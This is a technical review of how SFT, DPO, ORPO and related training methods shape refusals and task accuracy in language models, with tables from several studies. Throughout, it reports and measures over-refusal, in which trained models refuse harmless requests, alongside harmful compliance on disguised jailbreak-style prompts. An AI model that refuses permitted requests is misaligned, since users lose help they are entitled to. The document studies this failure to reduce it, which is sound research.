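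At the start of the example above, δ is 0.2. SFT pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 1, and the bracket adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.1. The bracket pushes the rejected response down with a weight of only 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04. DPO gives the upward and downward pushes equal weight.

This difference matters when the gradients of the two responses have a positive inner product. In the earlier DPO example, the chosen and rejected gradients had squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, and the chosen response lost probability. With ORPO's weights, the change in its log-probability is proportional to 1.1 × 4 − 0.04 × 5 = 4.2, so the chosen response gains probability.

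The same calculation for the rejected response gives 1.1 × 5 − 0.04 × 9, or about 5.1, so its probability rises too. With a small λ, ORPO can therefore make a harmful rejected response more likely if it shares enough with the chosen one, just as plain SFT can.

#### How λ changes the result

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ. At 0.1, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones did not lose any. At 0.5, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. At 1.0, both lost probability while the gap between them widened, so likelihood displacement can occur under ORPO too.

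The loss limits how far the chosen response's $P$ can fall. The odds-ratio loss can't go below zero, so if the total loss doesn't rise, the SFT loss can increase by at most λ times the initial odds-ratio loss. If both responses start with the same $P$, that initial loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The chosen response's $P$ can then fall by at most about 7% with λ at 0.1, but it can halve with λ at 1.0. These limits apply per token, so over a hundred tokens, a 7% fall in $P$ still makes the exact response about a thousand times less likely.

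λ also affected task performance. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark that GPT-4 scores, the model trained with λ at 1.0 did worse than the one trained with λ at 0.1 at extraction, maths and reasoning, but better at humanities and role-play, which have no single right answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that a larger λ makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen responses. Displacement could also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

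A λ of 1.0 doesn't always cause displacement. When Hong and colleagues used it to train OPT-350M on dialogue data, the probability of the chosen responses rose about as much as it did under SFT alone, while the probability of the rejected ones fell. A developer would therefore need to track the log-probability of the chosen responses during training instead of relying on a particular λ.

### An older test on maths and code

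Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024) made an early comparison of the two losses in *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models*. They had small models write solutions to maths and coding problems, and built preference pairs from better and worse attempts. In their ORPO-based method, a separate model scored each step of a solution, and these scores determined which solution was better.

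On GSM8K, DPO steadily lowered the probability that Gemma-2B assigned to the chosen solutions, while the ORPO-based method raised it. The table shows each model's accuracy on the benchmark it was trained for. MBPP is a set of basic programming problems. Chen and colleagues built the preference pairs for the first DPO column from final results, and those for the other two preference columns from step scores.

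| Model and benchmark | SFT | DPO, final results | DPO, step scores | ORPO, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, GSM8K | 13.75 | 7.43 | 9.63 | 16.22 |
| Gemma-2B, GSM8K | 31.54 | 27.98 | 28.35 | 38.15 |
| Phi-1.5, MBPP | 35.20 | 22.38 | 25.92 | 36.87 |
| Gemma-2B, MBPP | 29.75 | 16.47 | 19.17 | 31.83 |

DPO did worse than SFT in every row, and ORPO did better. Chen and colleagues attribute the DPO losses to the falling probability of the chosen solutions. The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, which both use step scores, though the methods may start from different models. However, DPO raised maths scores in some of Yan and colleagues' runs.

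The chosen responses in this experiment were mostly correct solutions, so keeping their probability high helped the model solve problems. With refusal data, the same mechanism keeps the probability of refusals high. The experiment supports using ORPO to improve a skill with preference pairs, but it does not show that ORPO preserves a skill during refusal training.

### What the supervised term leaves unprotected

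With λ at 0.1, an ORPO step on a refusal is mostly an SFT step on that refusal. In the worked example, SFT supplied 1.0 of the total upward weight of 1.1. ORPO can therefore do any damage that SFT on refusals can, including the loss of up to 31 points that Huang and colleagues found in a reasoning model. No term in ORPO rewards the model for answering harmless questions unless the dataset includes pairs where the preferred response answers one.

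ORPO may also keep training the model to imitate refusals for longer than DPO does. DPO's gradient shrinks as the model learns to favour the chosen response over the rejected one, while ORPO's SFT term keeps raising the probability of the chosen refusal until every token is nearly certain. If the data use a few stock openings such as "I'm sorry", extra epochs will keep making those openings more likely, and this may partly carry over to other prompts.

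Hong and colleagues found signs of such concentration on general data. They sampled five responses to each prompt and measured how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. For Phi-2, the average similarity was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after SFT followed by DPO. For Llama-2, the figures were much closer, at 0.90 and 0.89.

ORPO also has no reference model to limit how far the trained model drifts from its starting point. This may matter less for task performance than it seems, because DPO's reference model doesn't directly protect maths skills either, and Llama lost less general ability with ORPO than with DPO in the repair experiments.

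### ORPO on safety data

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared ORPO with SFT on three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. They trained all the parameters for three epochs at the same learning rate and set the weight on ORPO's odds-ratio loss to 0.1.

The table gives percentages. Harmful compliance is the attack success rate on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, most of which disguise a harmful request. The MMLU column covers 200 questions from five subjects, and a range means that repeated measurements of the same model gave different scores.

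| Model | Over-refusal on XSTest | Harmful compliance | MMLU subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 6.0 | 65.5 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 59.6 | 34.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 34.4 | 1.2 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.4 | 72.1 | |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT | 36.0 | 31.0 | 52.5–55.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 31.6 | 0.0 | 45.0–48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 17.2 | 33.3 | |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 62.4 | 7.4 | 55.5–59.0 |
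| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 32.0 | 3.8 | 49.5–57.0 |

After ORPO, the models complied with fewer harmful requests than after SFT and refused fewer harmless ones. The difference in over-refusal is large for Llama and Qwen but small for Gemma, where the confidence intervals overlap. However, all three models over-refused more after ORPO than their base versions did. Base models often don't use standard refusal phrases, so searching for those phrases may have undercounted their refusals.

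The lower MMLU scores may not be caused by ORPO itself, because the training data also differed. Nguyen and colleagues trained the SFT models on 16,000 general instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 safety examples from BeaverTails. ORPO needs two responses to each prompt, so they trained the ORPO models on 11,179 BeaverTails prompts instead. The ORPO models therefore had only safety data, without the general instructions that showed the SFT models how to answer ordinary questions. That alone could explain a lower score, because a base model must learn to answer a multiple-choice question with the letter of an option.

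The over-refusal result is more surprising, since one would expect a model trained without ordinary instructions to refuse more. The odds-ratio term may have helped, or the chosen responses may have contained fewer outright refusals than the SFT examples.

The MMLU scores are also noisy. With 200 questions, each score has a sampling error of more than 3 points. The Qwen ORPO model scored 49.5% in one measurement and 57.0% in another, although the researchers had set their intervention on its internal activations to zero strength both times. They note that the intervention software can change the results. Llama's 7-point gap between SFT and ORPO is no larger than this 7.5-point difference. Its ORPO score of 28.5% is close to the 25% that guessing would give.

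#### Do refusals explain the lower MMLU scores?

Another experiment in the study helps distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" for each model, the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then shifted the activations along this direction while the model generated text.

Shifting the Gemma ORPO model away from refusal lowered its over-refusal on XSTest from 31.6% to 20.4%, but its MMLU score stayed at 45.0%. If the model had been losing many points by refusing MMLU questions, the score should have risen. Refusals therefore probably explain little of Gemma's lower score, which leaves differences in format or knowledge as the remaining explanations.

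Shifting Llama towards refusal reduced its MMLU score to zero after both SFT and ORPO, while Gemma's scores stayed roughly stable. This suggests that Llama relies more than Gemma on the same internal mechanisms for refusals and ordinary answers. That would fit the repair experiments, where Llama lost more general ability than Gemma. But the evidence is weak, because a shift of the same size may disrupt one model far more than another, and a large shift can simply make the output incoherent.

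### Refusal wording mixed with answers

Training on refusals can also teach a model the wording of a refusal without making it withhold the answer. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (October 2026), Suresh, Dayal and colleagues tested this in models that answer questions about images. The questions were harmless, and refusal meant declining because the image did not contain enough evidence, for example when someone asked about an object outside the frame.

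One study compared SFT, DPO, ORPO and another preference method, SimPO, on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. It also tested whether the trained models had begun to refuse requests they could answer, by asking them to describe ordinary images. Training raised refusal rates on unanswerable questions more than instructions in the prompt did, but it also produced responses that combined refusal language with an attempted answer.

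Suresh and colleagues report this as a general effect of post-training, so it is not specific evidence against ORPO, but it does affect how to interpret refusal counts after ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals on XSTest by searching for stock phrases, which counts a mixed response as a refusal even if the user got a useful answer. Reading a sample of the responses would show how often this happens.

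### ORPO on task data

In January 2026, Vennemeyer and colleagues tested how well a model learns a task when trained with ORPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with six methods, using adapters of the same size and up to 800,000 tokens of data. The preference pairs contrasted safe and unsafe responses to maths problems, rather than consisting of refusals to harmful requests.

After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of GSM8K problems, while a model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5%. Inoculation prompting is SFT in which some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour, such as a logical fallacy, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. The inoculation-prompted model's accuracy stayed close to ordinary SFT's, so ORPO probably trailed SFT by a similar margin.

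ORPO gained little safety in return at this budget, with an attack success rate of 8.7% compared with 9.3% for inoculation prompting. Its maths accuracy was also consistently lower at budgets of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that learning the task and separating the pairs at the same time slows the model down when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

The 60.0% accuracy may even be lower than the model's accuracy before training. Zhang and colleagues measured 75% for an undamaged Llama-3.1-8B chat model in the repair experiments. The two studies may have used different prompts and scoring rules, which can change GSM8K scores by tens of points, so this comparison only gives a reason to check the model's score before training.

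Vennemeyer and colleagues print an ORPO loss that uses the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses instead of the log of the odds ratio. Their printed DPO loss also omits the reference model. These may be simplifications in the write-up, but if the code followed the formulas, the study tested variants of both methods.

The difference between the two ORPO formulas could affect the results. Suppose the chosen response has a $P$ of 0.8. To reduce the comparison part of the loss to 0.105, the rejected response's $P$ must fall to 0.31 with the odds ratio, but to 0.09 with the probability ratio. Hong and colleagues tested both on UltraFeedback and found that the probability ratio lowered the rejected responses' $P$ much faster. They warn that suppressing the rejected responses this strongly could damage the model's output. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave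 this part of the loss a weight of only 0.05, which would have reduced any such effect.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured how often the trained models endorsed narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic statements, which gives some evidence about drift. Endorsement rose at the largest budgets after SFT and DPO, but not measurably after ORPO, which has no reference model, or after a method that penalises distance from one. They suggest that ORPO's SFT term limits drift. It is also plausible that the ORPO model changed less because it learned less from the same data, since its maths accuracy was lower.

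## What does supervised warm-up before preference training change?

Developers usually run an SFT stage, known as a supervised warm-up, before DPO. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO on safety data with and without a warm-up. The warmed-up model gave better answers and fewer harmful ones, but most of the improvement came from the SFT. All the trained models also translated worse than the model they started from.

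### Three kinds of warm-up

The term covers three kinds of SFT, which can affect a model differently.

- General instruction tuning uses ordinary requests and answers that have nothing to do with the preference pairs. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained base models on Alpaca, a set of such examples, before running DPO on safety pairs. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, used a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, also ran DPO on an instruction-tuned model.
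- SFT on the chosen responses uses the same prompts as the preference pairs. With refusal data, the model mostly learns to refuse. Ren and Sutherland warmed their models up this way on general preference data, and Razin and colleagues did so in their one-token experiments.
- SFT on a mixture combines refusals with answers to ordinary requests. In Aakanksha and colleagues' main mixture, about 15% of the examples concerned safety. In the warm-up that Kumarage and colleagues used, the share was about half. Neither group tuned its model for a particular job first.

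A model "without a warm-up" has therefore usually been fine-tuned already. The multilingual study started from an instruction-tuned model, so its comparison measures the effect of a further round of SFT.

### Why developers warm a model up

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for responses that the reference model might have generated. Many datasets contain responses from people or other models, so the reference model may assign a very low probability to both responses in a pair. SFT on the chosen responses raises their probability, and the resulting model serves as the reference.

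SFT on the chosen response also teaches the features it shares with the rejected response, which DPO barely trains. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, so its effects cancel on an identical opening and mostly cancel on other shared features, such as the right language or the expected layout. A base model that cannot yet answer requests therefore needs some SFT first.

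Cherednichenko and Klypa call SFT on the chosen responses an "unconvincing mitigation". Some of DPO's theoretical guarantees require the responses to come from the reference model, and SFT does not meet that condition. The rejected responses still come from another source, and training on a few thousand chosen responses does not teach the model the full range of responses their author might have written. A warm-up could still improve results without restoring the guarantees.

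### Safety DPO with and without further SFT

Aakanksha and colleagues started from an early version of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model. They took harmful prompts in six languages and had a larger model, Command R+, write variations on them. Command R+ and a bigger Aya model each answered every prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer, so a chosen response could be a refusal, a careful answer or the less harmful of two bad ones.

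The main dataset had 5,457 of these safety pairs and 30,000 general ones. One copy of the model was trained on the pairs with DPO alone, another with SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO on the same pairs, and a third with SFT alone. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to general requests over the starting model's. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful responses in a sample, as judged by GPT-4 and by native speakers.

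| Model | Win rate | Harmful (GPT-4) | Harmful (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 30.8 | 56.7 |
| DPO only | 48.0 | 22.3 | 38.3 |
| SFT only | 67.4 | 11.2 | 25.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 71.0 | 14.4 | 30.5 |

DPO worked much better after the SFT warm-up, on both quality and safety. But SFT alone achieved nearly the same win rate as SFT followed by DPO, with slightly fewer harmful responses. On a larger set of translated prompts, SFT reduced harmful responses by 56.6%, and SFT followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7%. GPT-4 could also declare a tie, so the 48% win rate for DPO alone does not mean that it made answers worse.

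The warm-up's benefit cannot come only from teaching the model to refuse. When Aakanksha and colleagues used only general pairs, with no safety data, the harm rate was still 9.6 points lower with the warm-up than without it. The chosen responses may have reflected some of the caution of the models that wrote them.

The training settings put DPO at a disadvantage. SFT used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and DPO used 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 600 times lower. With 128 pairs in each batch, one pass through the data takes about 277 steps, and the learning rate rose gradually over the first 150. (This increase is also called warm-up, but it is unrelated to supervised warm-up.) The researchers had tried a DPO rate ten times higher before settling on this one. Without the SFT stage, the model received only DPO's smaller updates, so the comparison partly measures how much the weights changed.

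Training a copy with SFT for longer, without DPO, would help to separate the value of DPO from the value of further training. The study also has no measure of over-refusal. A model that refuses harmless requests would probably lose some of the general comparisons, but the requests in those comparisons did not look suspicious, so a large rise in over-refusal could leave the win rate almost unchanged.

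The translation results are more relevant to a developer with a tuned model. The starting model scored higher than all the trained ones on FLORES-200, a translation benchmark, both into and out of English. Aakanksha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of translation examples in the training data. Warm-up on 30,000 good general answers therefore did not protect a skill that was missing from those answers. A developer who leaves the tuned task out of the training mixture risks the same loss.

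### How a warm-up can make things worse

A warm-up on refusals alone can do the same damage as any other SFT on refusals, including the loss of accuracy that Huang and colleagues saw in their reasoning models. Mixing in ordinary answers does not remove the risk entirely. In Kumarage and colleagues' experiment, over-refusal rose after the warm-up, and DPO then increased it further.

DPO does not automatically repair this damage, because it uses the warmed-up model as its reference and measures every later change from there. Only pairs that favour a helpful answer over a needless refusal would push the model back towards answering.

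A long warm-up can also make DPO more disruptive. Ren and Sutherland found that the chosen and rejected responses lost more probability during DPO after a longer SFT stage. The squeezing effect may explain this, since SFT concentrates probability on the chosen responses and leaves the rejected ones less likely.

Suppose a model has four possible one-token responses: the chosen one (A), the rejected one (D) and two others, including B. The table shows what happens to B when training pushes D down with the same step size as in the earlier squeezing example. It leaves out DPO's upward push on A.

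| Warm-up | A | B | C | D | B after the push | Share of B left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, on A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.092 | 46% |
| Long, on A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 21% |
| On both A and D | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.081 | 58% |

After the long warm-up, B loses nearly four fifths of its probability in one step, although training never targets it. This does little harm if B is a differently worded refusal, but if B is a helpful reply to a borderline request, the model becomes less likely to help.

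Leaving out the warm-up does not prevent displacement, which Razin and colleagues also saw in models without an initial SFT stage. But a long warm-up can worsen displacement that has other causes.

### Training on the rejected responses first

Ren and Sutherland propose a warm-up on both the chosen and the rejected responses, followed by ordinary DPO. The warm-up is meant to make the rejected response likely enough that pushing it down squeezes the other responses less, as in the last row of the table. This seems counterintuitive, because the model first learns to give answers that DPO will then discourage.

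They compared this with the usual pipeline, using two epochs of SFT and then the same DPO for both. ChatGPT and Claude 3 judged which model gave the better responses. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model trained on both responses.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the model that had also trained on the rejected responses was slightly worse, as one would expect. After DPO it was better, although the judges disagreed about how much. As the theory predicts, responses outside the pairs lost probability more slowly, and the most likely tokens gained it more slowly. These results come from general preference data and do not include accuracy at maths or any other task.

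With refusal data, the method would often mean training a model on harmful answers and relying on DPO to remove them. Aakanksha and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the first step reduces safety. In one SFT variant, they trained on a random response from each pair instead of the chosen one. Using the chosen responses improved safety by 7.4 points with the main mixture and by 12.2 points with safety data alone. They did not report results for DPO applied to the models trained on random responses, so it is unclear how much of that difference DPO would recover. The risk is much smaller when both responses are refusals, because the warm-up then contains no harmful answers.

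### How DPO can undo the warm-up

A warm-up can also fail because the model forgets it. Fernando and colleagues argue that a model trained in two stages gradually forgets what it learned in the first, because each step of the second stage reduces only the second loss. In their view, DPO's reference model cannot prevent this, because the preference data differ from the SFT data.

In a toy example with one adjustable number, θ, the SFT loss is θ² and the DPO loss is (θ − 1)². SFT brings θ to 0, and DPO then moves it to 1, where the SFT loss is 1 and the average of the two losses is 0.5. At θ = 0.5, the average would be 0.25. Training longer in each stage does not help, because DPO still ends at the minimum of its own loss. Stopping DPO early would help in this example, but the developer would have to know when to stop.

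Fernando and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified language model in which only the final scoring of responses can change. For some datasets, two-stage training never approaches the best compromise, however long each stage runs. The proof covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order. It also shows only that such datasets exist, not whether refusal pairs and maths solutions conflict in this way.

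#### Alternating between SFT and DPO

One solution is to reduce both losses at once:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{DPO}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here λ is the weight on DPO, not the weight in the ORPO loss. Computing both losses at every step lengthened training by up to 58% on Llama-3-8B, so Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that usually compute only one loss per step.

The simpler method, ALRIGHT, picks one of the two losses at random at each step. With λ at 0.25, about one step in four uses a preference pair and the rest use SFT examples. On average, the updates match those of the combined loss. In the simplified model, the method gets arbitrarily close to the best compromise if training runs long enough.

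MAXRIGHT picks the loss that is further from its best achievable value, after weighting. Suppose λ is 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.50 and its best value is 0.30, while the SFT loss is 1.40 and its best value is 1.25. The weighted distances are 0.10 and 0.075, so the next step uses DPO. The developer first has to estimate the two best values in separate training runs. To save time, the researchers compared the losses only every ten steps.

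The experiments applied the methods to Llama-3-8B with adapters. SFT used the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, and DPO used pairs from hh-rlhf, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The two-stage model went through SFT first, then DPO. Its three versions spent one, two or three of their four epochs on DPO, corresponding to λ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers over the chosen responses in hh-rlhf.

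| Percentage | SFT, then DPO | Combined loss | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, λ = 0.25 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| MMLU, λ = 0.5 | 72.8 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 73.4 |
| MMLU, λ = 0.75 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 75.5 | 74.2 |
| Win rate, λ = 0.25 | 57.2 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 86.6 |
| Win rate, λ = 0.5 | 65.6 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 86.1 |
| Win rate, λ = 0.75 | 59.4 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 83.8 |

ALRIGHT beat two-stage training on MMLU by up to 2.8 points, which is the basis for the paper's headline gain of up to 3%. But ALRIGHT scored slightly lower than two-stage training at the middle setting, and MAXRIGHT scored lower at the first. The scores also show little forgetting of knowledge. Going from one epoch of DPO to three, with correspondingly less SFT, lowered the two-stage model's score by only half a point. The table has no score from just before DPO, which is needed to measure the forgetting directly.

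The scores are also higher than expected. Guan and colleagues measured about 65% for the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B, so the two groups may have used different questions or scoring rules. A 2.8-point difference would be well beyond sampling error on the full set of 14,000 questions, but not on a few hundred.

ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT beat two-stage training by a much larger margin in win rate, 20 to 31 points. In one sample, when asked what goes in a tackle box, the two-stage model began its reply with "Lures for fish. And stuff." The alternating models listed hooks, lures, sinkers and floats in full sentences. The two-stage model seems to have picked up the casual style of the hh-rlhf conversations and lost the thorough style of the GPT-4 answers. A judge from the GPT-4 family may also rate text in its own style more highly, which would exaggerate the difference.

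For a model tuned on GSM8K, the equivalent method would be to continue SFT on maths solutions between DPO steps on refusals. This would reinforce the maths skill throughout refusal training instead of only before it. Fernando and colleagues did not test this, and their SFT data were general instructions, not a task whose accuracy they then measured.

### When DPO leaves the model's answers unchanged

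Menezes and colleagues had a different problem. DPO seemed to succeed during training but did not make their 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model refuse. After instruction tuning on 291,223 examples, the model gave safe responses to only about 1–3% of harmful requests. They had tried DPO twice on the previous version, and then tried it on this one with about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful responses and a second dataset. None of the three attempts stopped the model from complying with harmful requests.

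One of the earlier attempts paired good refusals with harmful answers that the model had written. By the end of training, accuracy on the pairs was close to 100%, meaning that in almost every pair the model gave the refusal a higher probability relative to the harmful answer than the reference model did. Yet it refused none of 16 harmful requests that were not in the training data, and its answers to the training prompts did not change.

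The logged figures help explain this. The run had a margin of 1.03, which is normally β times the gap that DPO widens, so with β at 0.1 the gap was 10.3. The chosen refusals had gained 8.5 in log-probability and the harmful answers had lost 1.8. A gain of 8.5 makes a refusal about 5,000 times more likely, but a refusal that started at a log-probability of −60 would still be at −51.5, and the model would almost never write it.

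Whether a model refuses depends mostly on the first token or two of its answer. If training raises the probability of a refusal's opening word from 0.0001 to 0.005, the model will still start nearly every answer by complying. The DPO loss does not show this, because DPO computes the probability of each later token given the refusal's earlier tokens. A model can therefore become much better at continuing a refusal without becoming likely to start one.

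Menezes and colleagues describe the margin of 1.03 as perfect, but a margin has no upper limit. The DPO loss at that margin is still about 0.31, well above the 0.05 that a gap of 30 would give. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, compared with the 3 × 10⁻⁵ that Zhang and colleagues used for DPO with adapters. Longer training or a higher learning rate might have changed the model's answers. The experiment is good evidence that developers should check what a model writes instead of relying on training accuracy, but weaker evidence that DPO could not have worked.

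It also contrasts with Guan and colleagues' DPO runs on released chat models, which reduced attack success to nearly zero in two of three models. Those models could already refuse, so DPO only had to make refusals more common. The Portuguese model almost never refused, even after general instruction tuning. A warm-up that included refusals might have given DPO a behaviour to reinforce, but Menezes and colleagues did not try DPO again after teaching the model to refuse.

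#### Supervised safety training instead of DPO

They trained an adapter by SFT on a mixture of 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests and 1,700 general examples. The resulting model gave safe responses to 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. They used SFT in place of DPO, so these results show what a mixed warm-up can do on its own.

The share of general examples greatly affected how often the model refused harmless prompts. An early version with 10.6% general data refused half of the 34 harmless prompts in a smaller test. In a more controlled experiment, the researchers kept the refusals and helpful answers fixed and varied the share of general data. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with a 10% share to 5.9% with a 50% share, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. The rise is two prompts, so it may be chance. Safety, measured on only 16 prompts, stayed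 at 100% up to a 30% share and was between 87.5% and 93.8% beyond that.

The number of refusals stayed the same, so increasing the share of general data also increased its amount and the number of training steps. The experiment can't separate the effect of the proportion from the effect of the amount. Either way, it suggests that a warm-up of mostly refusals is a poor choice.

The table shows general ability before and after the supervised safety training. The first two tests are Portuguese versions of MT-Bench and IFEval.

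| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | 2.54 | 2.67 |
| IFEval (%) | 27.8 | 22.2 |
| Text classification (F1, %) | 45.0 | 45.1 |
| Three multiple-choice exams (%) | 19.4, 23.8, 23.4 | 20.1, 25.2, 23.3 |

Menezes and colleagues attribute the drop on IFEval to the safety training. However, every IFEval score they report is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that the test had 36 prompts and the model passed two fewer after training. The exam scores can't show a loss, because the model was guessing before and after training. The classification scores are the best evidence that the training did little damage, although a model this weak had little ability to lose.

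### Does ORPO make a warm-up unnecessary?

Hong and colleagues claim that ORPO needs no separate SFT stage, because its loss already includes SFT on the chosen responses. The claim is reasonable when the warm-up would be SFT on those same responses, because that warm-up would largely repeat what ORPO already does.

ORPO may not be able to replace the other two kinds, because with refusal data its built-in SFT teaches refusals. A base model would therefore learn little about answering ordinary requests, as may have happened in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

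ORPO also makes it harder to mix in examples of the task. Fernando and colleagues point out that such methods restrict the use of different datasets for SFT and preference training. A GSM8K solution has no rejected counterpart, so it doesn't fit the ORPO loss as it stands. The developer would have to pair it with a wrong solution or take separate SFT steps on the maths data, which would bring back the supervised training ORPO was meant to remove.

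## Which changes to the data or the loss preserve task performance?

Rewriting the refusal data in the model's own words recovered the most task performance. In one reasoning model, SFT on the original refusals cut average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while SFT on the rewritten ones left it at 48.7%. Among the changes to the loss, IPO and a newer method called Suan preserved general knowledge better than DPO, but models trained with them gave more harmful answers.

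Each remedy also tests a proposed cause. If training on pairs of similar responses lowers task performance, removing those pairs should prevent the decline. If performance falls because the model moves too far from its starting point, limiting that movement should reduce the decline. Several of these studies measured refusals but not task performance, so they test some causes much better than others.

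### Removing pairs that are too similar

Razin and colleagues found that DPO made two chat models refuse less when most of their training pairs contained two refusals. To test whether the similarity between the paired responses caused this, they ranked the pairs by a length-normalised CHES score, which is higher when the model represents the two responses more similarly. They then trained new copies of the models on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores.

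They compared this with three alternatives. Two were the runs described earlier, one on all the pairs and one on human-labelled responses from other models, where refusals had not collapsed. The third used all the pairs but added the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss.

Filtering the data and adding an SFT term both prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised refusal rates more. Filtering did more than reduce the amount of training, because that alone would have left refusal rates near their starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again above 15%.

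A developer who samples both responses from the model may therefore have to discard most of the pairs. Most of the high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals. Keeping only the pairs with one of each would probably have much of the same effect, and would need only a judge model to label the responses.

These results are good evidence that similar pairs caused the loss of refusals, but not about maths or any other task, because the outcome was the refusal rate. The added SFT term, like the one built into ORPO, protects whatever text it is computed on, which here was mostly refusals. To protect a tuned task, a developer would have to compute the term on examples of that task, much as in the alternating training described earlier.

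### Adding harmless requests

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested how harmless examples affect refusals in five chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. They measured benign refusal (B), or over-refusal, as the percentage of harmless prompts a model refuses, and harmful-prompt refusal (H) as the percentage of harmful prompts it refuses. A good model has a low B and a high H.

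Training on refusals alone raised both rates to nearly 100%. After ten SFT steps of 32 examples each, ALLaM and Llama refused nearly every harmless prompt. The two Qwen models took about 30 steps to pass 80%.

Mixing in ordinary answers prevented this collapse. For four of the models, the selected mixture was 95% harmless examples and 5% refusals. The fifth, Fanar, needed 20% refusals to reach an H of about 90%. Zbib and colleagues did not keep the amount of training equal across mixtures, so the best proportions are specific to their runs. But the models needed far fewer refusals than ordinary answers, as did Menezes and colleagues' Portuguese model.

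#### Does DPO need pairs that reject needless refusals?

The researchers then ran DPO on 10,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones. For the harmful prompts, the chosen response was a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer. For the harmless prompts, they tried two kinds of pairs: two helpful answers of different quality, and a helpful answer preferred over a refusal.

The second kind should reduce over-refusal more, because it directly lowers the probability of needless refusals. The table lists B, then H, as percentages for each stage.

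| Model | Original | After mixed SFT | DPO, two helpful answers | DPO, helpful answer over refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar-9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | 30.1 / 97.2 | |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |

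After DPO, both Qwen models refused fewer requests of every kind, while Llama and Fanar refused more. The type of harmless pair made little difference. Llama even over-refused slightly more after training on pairs in which the rejected response was a needless refusal.

This may be because the harmless prompts came from a general preference collection, so most were probably requests that the models would have answered anyway. Learning to prefer a recipe over a refusal to give one may do little to teach a model to answer a harmless medical question that sounds dangerous. Pairs built from harmless prompts that sound dangerous might work better, but this experiment did not include a set made specifically of them.

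DPO's effects are mostly larger than the variation between repeated SFT runs, where H had a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points. But the DPO results come from single runs, and the labels contain errors. On a balanced sample of responses, the automatic judge gave a B of 16.7% and an H of 82.0%, while human annotators gave 23.3% and 76.7%, so the judge seems to understate over-refusal.

H also differs from safety. Of 44 responses to harmful prompts that annotators did not count as effective refusals, 25 were harmful. The other 19 mixed a refusal with an answer, were confused, or steered the user towards something safe.

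#### The order of the examples

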